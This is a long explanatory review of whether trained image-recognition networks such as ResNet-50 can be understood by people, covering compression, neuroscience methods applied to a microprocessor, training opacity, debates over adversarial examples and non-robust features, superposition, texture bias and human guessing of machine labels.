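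Engineers can shrink an image-recognition network, for example by distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate it. According to Lillicrap and Kording, work up to 2019 indicated that networks trained on ImageNet could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That is 256 times fewer than ResNet-50 has, but still far too many to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording add that the shrunken networks are in no meaningful sense understandable to humans. Researchers had not even managed to turn networks that only read handwritten digits into a form that people find readable.

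So compactness is not enough for understanding, even if it is necessary. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records into three laws, and *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) uses this example to ask why some compressions are more illuminating than others. A zip file of Brahe's tables would also be shorter than the tables, but it wouldn't explain anything about planets.

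A network can also contain less detail than its number of weights suggests. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that a network can reach the same loss by memorizing its training data, which uses a relatively large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses few. The paper reports experiments on compressing the Pythia language models with several techniques, such as storing each weight less precisely. How far a model could be compressed was closely correlated with a mathematical estimate of its complexity. The experiments suggest that researchers can measure how much of its size a network needs, though they don't give a figure for ResNet-50.

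### Must an explanation contain all the detail?

The argument from the world's detail is convincing as a reason why a person could not memorize ResNet-50 or any equally accurate substitute. If recognizing a thousand kinds of object takes a large number of separate facts, then any system that recognizes them as well as ResNet-50 does must contain those facts.

An explanation serves a different purpose from a copy. A printed telephone directory cannot be condensed without losing information, because nobody can derive one person's number from another's. But anyone can understand how it works in a minute, since the names are in alphabetical order and each has a number next to it. With this explanation and the directory, a person can answer any question about it and predict what will happen if a printer swaps two numbers.

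An account of ResNet-50 might similarly consist of a short method and a long list of visual facts stored on a computer. Lillicrap and Kording themselves suggest dividing the description of a brain into compact principles and incompressible data. But they look for the principles in the learning rules and say little about whether the trained system might also have some.

The directory is easy to use because each question depends on only one entry. People could look up the facts behind a ResNet-50 decision and understand it if there were a few dozen of them, but a list would help little if the decision depended on hundreds of thousands of facts that all interacted. The disagreement is therefore about how many of its stored details a network combines in a single decision, and the total amount of detail doesn't determine that number.

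### Why a network is not like a gas

Some neuroscientists hope to understand the brain without listing every detail. A few variables, such as temperature and pressure, describe a gas well enough to predict and control it, and perhaps a few well-chosen variables could do the same for a brain or a trained network.

Lillicrap and Kording think this analogy fails for difficult tasks. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, but each cell in a brain may be unique, and its connections can carry traces of experience from as far back as the animal's birth. They also argue that a compact model could not perform a task such as recognizing objects, because it would lack the details of the world that the task requires.

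The first objection applies to ResNet-50 as well. If someone shuffled all its weights, their average would stay exactly the same, but the network would no longer recognize cats. No average over the weights can therefore explain what it does. (An engineer can reorder the units within a layer if every connection moves along with its unit, but this only relabels the network.)

An airliner's parts aren't interchangeable either, but engineers understand it without averages, by grouping the parts according to what they do. The failure of the gas analogy rules out a short account of a network based on averages, but one based on what its parts do may still be possible. The second objection again concerns a model that can do the network's job, and an explanation doesn't need to do that job.

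Despite their argument, Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility that humans could understand trained networks. They accept that simplified models can be useful, such as for predicting eye movements. They also write that it "may thus eventually be possible to meaningfully understand a network trained on ImageNet", since many things that once seemed impossible turned out to be possible. Researchers might find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Lillicrap and Kording's test for such a language is whether a programmer could use it to write a powerful image-recognition network directly, without training it. They also say that understanding may be impossible, in which case researchers should look for a proof, or that only some future superhuman intelligence may achieve it.

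Some researchers have no doubt that an ImageNet network is easier to understand than a human brain, because they have all the information about the network and can run any experiment on it.

### What brain research finds in a chip

Brains resemble trained networks in that no engineer planned their connections. But researchers can't observe a whole human brain in detail, so when they fail to explain it, they can't tell whether they lack data or good methods. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, separated these two possibilities by applying the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, for which they had all the data and already knew how it worked.

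In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik made fun of his own field with a similar comparison, which *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells. In his version, an engineer who wants to understand a radio traces the components and draws the circuit, while a biologist gets a hundred radios, snips a transistor out of each, and notes which ones buzz.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, including 3,510 transistors of the main type. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this reconstruction to record every transistor and wire. They treated starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's three "behaviours".

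Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a unit that adds them and then storing the result. The adding unit is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful method would have recovered at least part of this hierarchy.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients or animals with damage to one part of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting. Another 200 transistors were necessary for exactly two games, and 186 for only one. Disabling most of the others had no effect. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need at that moment and another didn't, so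 it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

They also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, as a brain cell might respond to a certain stimulus. The researchers knew from the chip's design that the strongly responding transistors they showed had no direct connection with brightness.

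Other methods did somewhat better:

- An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types. Some of these matched real roles in the circuit, although all the transistors are physically of one type.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical method for finding which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers, where the chip keeps numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the opposite direction.
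- A method that summarizes the activity of all the transistors in six patterns found patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing.

Several of these findings are correct, but together they don't give the account of the chip that students learn. Jonas and Kording write that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the methods they were using. Better experiments would control which operation the chip performs at a given moment. Better theories would also help, because someone who expects to find adders can search for them.

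The study weakens any argument that a system is incomprehensible because attempts to explain it have failed. Researchers who study image networks also switch off units and compare activations with properties of the picture. If these methods give a confused result, the network may still have a short explanation, as the chip does. The study also shows that a method can give a clear but misleading answer, so a "cat unit" could be as illusory as a Donkey Kong transistor.

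The example of the 6502 microprocessor doesn't show that every network has a short explanation. Jonas and Kording knew in advance that the chip had one because people designed it, but nobody knows whether ResNet-50 does.

### Why training is hard to foresee

Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of ignorance about a network. Prediction opacity, much like Boge's what-opacity, is ignorance of what the trained network has learned. Learning opacity is ignorance of how the weights develop during training, including large-scale effects such as how quickly the loss falls. It is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the data led to the final weights.

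The philosophers Stein and Raidl compare training with complex systems in nature and find three shared properties. One is sensitivity to the starting point. Before training, engineers draw a network's initial weights at random from a chosen range. Stein and Raidl cite one experiment in which a network learned with one range and failed to learn with another, and a second in which the choice of range changed the error rate by up to 12 percent. These experiments varied the range rather than making tiny changes to individual weights, so they show a weaker sensitivity than Lorenz's weather model does. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that whether the result counts as sensitivity depends on what one calls a small change.

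The second property is feedback. A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can illustrate it. The network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and it is trained to turn an input of 1 into an output of 6. The loss is the squared error, so the gradient for *a* is 2 × (*ab* − 6) × *b*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, this gradient is 2 × (3 − 6) × 3 = −18. If *b* is 1 instead, it is 2 × (1 − 6) × 1 = −10. Each weight's change depends on the other weight, and both gradients are different at the next step. In ResNet-50, 25.6 million weights influence each other in this way. Stein and Raidl suggest that such feedback may be why researchers struggle to find a useful theory of training for realistic networks and must rely on experiments.

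What a network learns also depends on the training data and their order. In an early experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, a network learned to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it did on new shapes depended on whether it first practised on simple examples, such as squares and circles, and for how long. In another case, researchers made a change invisible to people in a single training picture, and the retrained network gave different answers for 16 of 30 test pictures.

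Unlike forecasters, machine-learning researchers know the starting point exactly and can repeat a training run. But they often cannot predict even roughly what a change will do until they try it. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", because a procedure without sensitivity, feedback or dependence on data would not learn the way neural networks do. They add that efforts to reduce opacity might be a "pipe dream", except for building interpretable methods from the start.

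### Does an opaque history make an opaque result?

The "pipe dream" remark is stronger than the argument supports. Even if nobody could ever explain how training arrived at ResNet-50's weights, people might still find out what those weights do.

The network with two weights is a simple case. With a step size of 0.01, training from *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 ends near 1.80 and 3.34. Training from 3 and 1 ends near 3.34 and 1.80, and training from 1 and 1 ends with both weights near 2.45. Someone who finds one of these trained networks cannot tell how long it was trained or exactly which weights it started with, but they can see that it multiplies its input by 6 and that doubling *a* would make it multiply by 12.

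Nobody can reconstruct every mutation and accident that shaped the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. Yet Lillicrap and Kording say scientists should be good at modelling this reflex, because it deals with a simple part of the world. In their view, how hard a trained system is to understand depends on the complexity of its task, not on its history.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, distinguish two reasons why people may not understand a network. One is that an automatic procedure set the weights, so nobody received an explanation when the network was built. Researchers could in principle make up for this by analysing the network afterwards. The other is that the explanation can be too complicated to grasp, which analysis wouldn't fix. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom they quote, argues that even if people could write down the equations inside a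 trained network, these would have so many terms that they would still be much harder to understand than traditional models. Learning opacity explains why nobody received an explanation along with ResNet-50, but not how complicated that explanation would be.

*The Opacity of Descent* takes a similarly strong view of training, which it calls a regime of "essential opacity". Its abstract states that researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find, and that they understand a network's learned features only after training. Even so, features that researchers understand only after training are still comprehensible to humans.

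We also can't infer what a particular network has learned from a theory of how networks learn. A full theory of learning would not list the features in ResNet-50, just as a full theory of how children learn languages would not list the words of Finnish.

Learning opacity does make networks harder to study. Because people cannot work out a network's features from its training code, they have to examine each trained network directly, and what they learn about one may not hold for the next. For example, two copies of ResNet-50 that started from different weights could label the same photographs correctly for different reasons, and researchers would then have to repeat much of their analysis for the second copy.

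## Do networks use image patterns that people cannot see?

Suppose every picture in a collection shows either a cat or a dog and has 10,000 grey pixels. On average, each pixel is 0.05 standard deviations brighter in the cat pictures. The standard deviation measures how much a pixel typically varies among pictures of the same animal. If it is 20 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, the average difference between cats and dogs is one step. Someone who guessed the animal from one pixel would be right about 51 percent of the time.

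If the pixels vary independently, adding them up works far better. The difference between the animals grows with the number of pixels, but the random variation grows only with its square root. In units of one pixel's standard deviation:

```
difference between the average sums     10,000 × 0.05  =  500
standard deviation of a sum             √10,000        =  100
separation                              500 / 100      =  5 standard deviations
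```

A rule that labels a picture "cat" whenever its sum is above the midpoint between the two averages will be right more than 99 percent of the time. But darkening every pixel of a cat picture by one step lowers its sum by 500, which is the whole difference between the two averages. The picture looks the same, but the rule now almost always labels it "dog".

A person can understand this rule from one sentence and can explain why it works and why it fails, but could not tell what it measures by looking at the pictures.

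In real photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together, which weakens the effect. If the pixels came in blocks of 100, with every pixel in a block equally bright, there would be only 100 independent clues, the separation would shrink to half a standard deviation, and the rule would be right about 60 percent of the time. The arithmetic shows that an invisible pattern can be informative, but experiments are needed to find out whether photographs contain such patterns and whether networks use them.

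### Small changes computed to fool a network

Darkening the cat picture by one step per pixel is an adversarial perturbation, a small, deliberately computed change to an image that alters the network's answer. An attacker can find such a change for a real network with the same calculus used to train the network. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, picks a wrong label, and computes how each pixel should change to make that label more probable. They then change all the pixels slightly, trim the total change if it exceeds a set limit, and repeat. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent.

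*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) reproduces a famous early case in which a network classified a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Many such perturbations also fooled other networks, and even produced the same wrong label. This surprised researchers, who had expected each perturbation to fool only the network it was computed for. These shared errors would be a strange coincidence if every perturbation exploited an accident in one network's weights.

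### Features that help but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks had learned something true about the photographs. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, rescaled so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. With two classes, the label *y* is +1 for one (say, cats) and −1 for the other. Their definitions then compare the feature with the label, before and after the worst change δ that an attacker may make:

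```
useful:            average of  y · f(x)                        ≥ ρ   for some ρ > 0
robustly useful:   average of  (minimum over δ of y · f(x+δ))  ≥ γ   for some γ > 0
```

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ set to 0. The sum of the 10,000 pixels is an example. Its usefulness is 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match with the label, but changing every pixel by one step lowers it to −0.93. A single pixel has a usefulness of only 0.025. A feature would be robust if it were 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog and the allowed changes could shift it by at most 0.1, because an attack would only lower its usefulness from 1 to 0.9.

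Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful, whether or not people can recognize them. The formulas don't refer to human eyesight either. Human eyesight becomes relevant when researchers decide which changes to an image to allow, usually ones too small for people to notice.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, as far as possible, nothing else did.

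1. They trained a network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.
2. They assigned each training picture a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "deer" for every cat.
3. They perturbed each picture slightly until the network classified it as the target class.
4. They gave the perturbed picture the target class as its label, so that a person would see a cat labelled "deer".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures only, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

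They did this with CIFAR-10, which contains tiny colour pictures in ten classes, and with Restricted ImageNet, a part of ImageNet sorted into a few broad classes. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation limit was equivalent to changing every colour value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
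| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The results with fixed labels are stronger evidence, although the accuracy is lower. In that training set, every image that looks like a cat is labeled "deer", so a network that learned from what people can see would call ordinary cats deer and score close to zero. To get 43.7 percent right, the new network must have learned to associate the faint perturbation with "deer". Ordinary photographs of deer must also contain something like it. If the perturbation had merely exploited an accident in the first network's weights, learning to detect it would not have helped the second network recognize ordinary deer.

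The idea also explains why perturbations transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on pictures with fixed target labels. The better a design then did on ordinary pictures, the more often perturbations computed for the original ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that design. We would expect this if the networks learn similar fragile features from the same data.

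They also tried the reverse and filtered out the fragile features. To do this, they used a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which each step finds the worst allowed change to a picture and then adjusts the weights to classify the changed picture correctly. They generated training pictures that kept only the features this robust network responds to. An ordinary network trained on these pictures was accurate and hard to fool.

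This second result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with an attack that can change each colour value by up to 8 steps. The adversarially trained network classified 61.6 percent of the attacked pictures correctly, but the network trained on the filtered pictures classified only 2.0 percent correctly. They conclude that the filtered pictures still contained non-robust features. They also repeated the experiments with random and fixed target labels and confirmed that the new networks learn to classify ordinary pictures.

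### Invisible is not the same as incomprehensible

Ilyas and colleagues write that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, people cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to humans and faithful to what the network computes. Suppose a network calls a picture a deer partly because of the antlers and partly because of a faint pattern across the whole image. An explanation that highlights only the antlers makes sense to people but leaves out part of the reason. In their view, researchers who want faithful explanations that people can understand have to train networks differently, so that they use features people recognize.

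This is convincing if an explanation has to point at something visible. But the paper also describes non-robust features as brittle and "(thus) incomprehensible to humans", which does not follow. For example, the sum of 10,000 pixel values is brittle and people cannot see it, but it can be explained in one sentence.

A feature that people cannot see can still be of a familiar kind, such as a color. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, suggests that a perturbation that changes a network's label from "dog" to "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. People wouldn't notice the tint, but they would easily understand that blue suggests a plane.

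Most of the perturbations that fool real networks look like noise, and nobody has a one-sentence description of them. How much one pixel matters can depend on the rest of the picture, so the real patterns are probably more complicated than a sum of separate pixel effects. People can't see these patterns, but that doesn't settle whether the patterns have short descriptions.

### Does every perturbation carry information?

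The journal *Distill* published several responses to Ilyas and colleagues, along with their replies. One worry was that the perturbed pictures might contain faint versions of visible features.

The feature in the earlier example is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. With random target labels, half of the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 and a new network can't learn from it. But if the perturbation raises the feature by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog", the averages become 0.1 and −0.1, and a network can learn from this difference even though the feature is robust and people can see it. With fixed labels, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, so the same perturbation only raises the feature from −1 to −0.9, and the average for "cat" stays negative.

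*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with ten features from a simple robust classifier. A model limited to these features and trained on the pictures with random target labels classified 23.5 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Goh regards this as a weak lower bound, so robust features may account for more of the 63.3 percent. With fixed labels, the same method gave 6.81 percent, which is worse than guessing, so Goh finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy in that experiment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, the original team, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had designed the fixed-label version partly to rule out such leakage.

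Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on pictures that were all mislabelled but otherwise unchanged, and it still learned to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues may therefore have found only another case of learning from a network's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the same process occurs in both experiments, because useful features pass from one network to the next. For example, a fairly accurate network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse standing on grass "frog". A new network trained on many such errors will learn that green suggests "frog", which is often right.

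However, wrong labels like those for the horse can themselves carry information, because they depend on what is in the picture. When Ilyas and colleagues drew target labels at random, the labels were unrelated to the original pictures, so any information must have been in the perturbation.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some perturbations contain no useful feature. He trained one network as the target and ten others on the same task, then searched for image changes that fooled the target while the other ten still answered correctly. These changes fooled the target about 99 percent of the time but rarely fooled a newly trained network. In one version of the test, 0.8 percent of them fooled the new network, compared with 52.1 percent of ordinary perturbations.

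He then repeated the fixed-label experiment. Networks trained on pictures with his perturbations classified only 2.5 to 2.8 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, depending on how he limited the changes, compared with 23.7 to 33.2 percent for networks trained on pictures with ordinary perturbations. The networks trained on his pictures had learned from what people can see, and they labeled most ordinary cats "deer".

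Even with ordinary perturbations, the new network didn't always rely more on the invisible pattern. Under one kind of limit, 40.4 percent of its answers followed the visible features and 23.7 percent followed the invisible ones. Under the other, the figures were 27.3 and 33.2 percent. Engstrom and colleagues report that networks in their fixed-label experiment relied more on the non-robust features. Whether a network relies more on visible or invisible features evidently depends on the details of the set-up.

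In another experiment, Nakkiran used pictures that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white. No fragile pattern separates the two classes, and a sensible rule would withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran gave 10 percent of the pictures the wrong label and trained a network until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer for almost every test picture. The network was robust when he stopped training before it had fitted the wrong labels.

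Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial perturbations exploit features and others exploit bugs. He also objects to the definition of non-robust features. For every robust feature there is a fragile one that gives the same values on all natural pictures, so by this definition every collection of pictures contains non-robust features. For example, a whisker detector could also react to a special noise pattern that never occurs in photographs. An attacker could reverse the detector's output by adding that noise, but only the whiskers would help classify natural pictures. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition allows such combinations, but their experiment excludes them as the main explanation. In the fixed-label training set, the whiskers would have been associated with the wrong class, and the new network could have learned nothing about ordinary pictures from the noise.

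Engstrom and colleagues replied that their claim had always allowed for bugs. They had argued that useful non-robust features also exist, so removing bugs won't make networks robust. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images. This supports their view that perturbations transfer because they change features that networks share.

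### How common the bugs are

Crawford and colleagues used this link between transfer and features to build a measure. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different starting weights. They measured how much a perturbation changed the average output of these four, then divided that change by the typical difference in average output between ordinary pictures from the two classes involved. For a cat picture altered to be classified as a deer, a value of 1 means that the alteration changed the other networks' average output as much as substituting a real deer picture typically would. A value near 0 means that the perturbation fooled only the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an "adversarial bug".

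On CIFAR-10, many of the weakest perturbations that worked were bugs. Above a certain strength, most perturbations changed features that the networks shared. When the researchers randomly shifted, flipped, slightly rotated or recoloured the altered pictures, ordinary perturbations kept their effect 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for perturbations built to fool only one network. In the latter case, the network usually went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the two types lie on a continuum.

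So an invisible change could fool a network even if the network didn't use invisible patterns to classify ordinary photographs. The fixed-label experiment is better evidence, because the new network could succeed only if the patterns also occurred in ordinary photographs. But the experiment doesn't show how much the patterns contribute to a typical decision, because the 43.7 percent measures how well a network can do with them when the visible features mislead it.

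### Faint traces of many ordinary features

Two papers from 2025 propose that the cause lies in how networks store features. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. Suppose 500 features unrelated to fur each pass 2 percent of their activation on to "fur". In an ordinary photograph, few of them are active and the effect is negligible. But an attacker who raises all 500 by 0.1 raises "fur" by 500 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 1, because the tiny contributions add up as they did with the summed pixels.

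In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition causes adversarial examples, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, although vulnerability dipped at one arrangement of the features. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect sign of it in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features. The autoencoders reproduced the activations of robust versions of ResNet-18 more accurately than those of non-robust versions, as one would expect if robust networks overlap their features less. Gorton and Lewis could not reduce superposition in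 ResNet-18 to see whether that would make it robust, so they established the link in only one direction, from robustness to less superposition.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in small networks to predict adversarial perturbations. The perturbations that attacks found closely matched these predictions. When a network had enough room to store each class separately, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Perturbations transferred well only between networks that had arranged their features similarly. The transfer rate rose from 5 to 98 percent when the training data forced all the networks into the same arrangement.

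Stevinson and colleagues found similar effects in transformers that classify CIFAR-10 pictures. A perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", following the overlaps in the last layer. When the researchers compressed the information about all ten classes into two numbers, the overlaps predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. Superposition therefore seems to explain little in the last layer of a network with plenty of room, such as ResNet-50, which has 2,048 activations there for 1,000 classes. But a network can leave room unused. In transformers trained without compression, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the researchers increased the penalty on large weights. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

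Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelled pictures differently. They suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of features that are useful in their own right and overlap inside the network. If so, a noise-like pattern that a network classifies as "deer" might be a mixture of hundreds of faint, individually ordinary features rather than an alien concept. People could name each feature, though the full list might still be too long to grasp.

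### Knowledge or artefact?

Buckner thinks the debate about signal and noise has overlooked a third possibility, the artefact. Noise doesn't help with prediction, and a signal reflects what people want to know about. An artefact does help with prediction, but it is a product of the method of observation. A viewer can tell from a lens flare in a photograph where the sun is, although no bright disc was floating in front of the scene. Buckner also describes a forest on his cycling route in Germany where the flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine. Although the shimmering pattern he saw wasn't part of the forest, it was a perfect sign that he was there.

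A pattern can be real even if people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. These contrasts can matter in choosing a mate, so a biologist who dismissed them as artefacts would misunderstand the birds' behaviour.

It can be hard to tell whether an image network is using a pattern that comes from the objects in the pictures or one that comes from how the pictures were taken. Suppose most of the cat pictures in a collection came from one model of phone, whose sensor makes certain pixels slightly too bright. A network could use this pattern to recognize cats, and it would also work on test pictures from the same collection. The pattern would really be in the photographs, but it would come from the phone rather than the cats. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on pictures from the same collections as the training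 pictures, so their results don't rule out that the networks used patterns of this kind.

Buckner proposes three ways to find out which patterns are artefacts. Researchers could sort them into types and trace the causes of each. They could check whether very different methods find the same patterns, as sociologists do when no single survey method is reliable. They could also see whether changing the supposed property in the world has the expected effects.

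*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the second kind. The researchers generated CIFAR-10 pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the network learned to match two altered versions of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

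The lowest result was 79.1 percent of a method's normal accuracy with robust features and 30.7 percent with non-robust features. Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training, and compare them to a meaningless mark stamped on every training picture of a class.

By Buckner's standard the evidence is mixed, since the patterns carry over well between network designs but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues' result is also limited because they generated the non-robust pictures with a network trained with labels, so the pictures contained whatever that type of training had picked out. A shortcut is still part of how a network reaches its decisions. If a network classifies cats partly by sensor noise, a faithful explanation has to include the noise, though such an explanation would be easy to understand.

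Buckner also considers the opposite case, in which the patterns are real but people never learn to grasp them. He connects it to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green before some future date or blue after it. The puzzle is why people should expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that mostly works. But this sense may miss other properties that are just as useful for prediction, and networks might find them.

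Buckner gives protein folding as an example. The network AlphaFold beat the best traditional models on 40 of 43 proteins when it first entered a competition to predict protein shapes. Buckner speculates that its success may depend on patterns that people can't take in because they are spread over the whole protein chain. He thinks whether science should rely on such patterns depends on whether they are artefacts and on what scientists want to do with them.

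### Texture and small patches

Networks can also differ from people by giving more weight to patterns that people can see. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the object that the texture came from, while people tended to name the object that the shape came from. In the same year, Brendel and Bethge found that a network can classify ImageNet pictures well by scoring small patches separately and adding up the scores, without using the patches' arrangement.

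Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question the first finding. In the combined pictures, the texture often covered the background as well as the object, and it included colours and bits of outline. The participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one type of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A traditionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy after they smoothed away much of the texture, and 83 percent after they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels, it kept only 28 percent, while 20 human participants kept 76 percent. This network relied mainly on local shape and needed intact parts far more than people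 did.

Newer networks are closer to people in this respect. With modern training, the same ResNet-50 design kept 62 percent of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid, and ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65 percent. Networks trained on images together with text matched people best. Some designs, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended heavily on local shape.

The smoothing test also gives a rough idea of how much networks need fine detail, where many faint patterns would be. Smoothing removed about half of the fine variation in the pictures, but the older ResNet-50 still gave most of its correct answers. The pictures were easy, however, because Burgert and colleagues had mostly chosen ones that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence. Engstrom and colleagues discuss work by other researchers who trained networks on only the finest detail in images, and these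 networks also learned to classify.

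## Can people recognise those patterns under the right conditions?

Someone who notices nothing odd at a glance in a perturbed photograph might do better if they could compare it with another version of the same picture, choose from a short list of labels, or see the changes made fifty times stronger. Researchers have tried several such conditions, and the results depend heavily on which ones they chose.

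Most of these experiments use forced choice, so participants have to pick an answer even if they have no idea. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. The chance level is 50 percent with two labels and about 2 percent with 48.

### Guessing what a machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told online participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess those answers. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", which show no real object but are confidently classified as one by a network. Some are arrangements of lines and blobs, such as a golden blob that the network labels a bagel. Others look like the static on an untuned television.

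When participants chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time, and 98 percent of them picked it more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly good guide to how machines misclassify images.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often, on average, participants agreed with the machine in all eight experiments.

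| Images | Choice | Participants | Chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines and blobs | Machine's label or a random one | 185 | 50% | 74.2% |
| Lines and blobs | Machine's first or second choice | 181 | 50% | 61.6% |
| Lines and blobs | Machine's label among 48 | 161 | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Lines and blobs | "What is this?", with 48 labels | 174 | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Coloured static | Which of 8 images fits a label | 167 | 12.5% | 29.0% |
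| Altered handwritten digits | Which of the 9 other digits | 164 | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner | Machine's label or a random one | 195 | 50% | 73.5% |
| 3D objects with an added texture | Machine's label or a random one | 368 | 50% | 59.6% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but often not by much. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88 percent of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates when choosing from 48 labels. They counted anyone who matched the machine on at least two of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 percent of participants would pass this test by guessing at random. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images.

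People could agree with the network 10 percent of the time on average without recognizing the object, by narrowing the 48 labels down to ten plausible ones and then guessing. To test this explanation, Dujmović and colleagues gave 200 new participants four labels for each of ten images, which the network had classified with more than 99 percent confidence from all 1,000 labels. Half of the participants chose between the network's label and three random ones, and they agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time. The other half chose among labels that share a visible feature with the image. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network calls a volcano, for example, the choices were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group agreed with the network 28.5 percent of the time, where chance was 25 percent.

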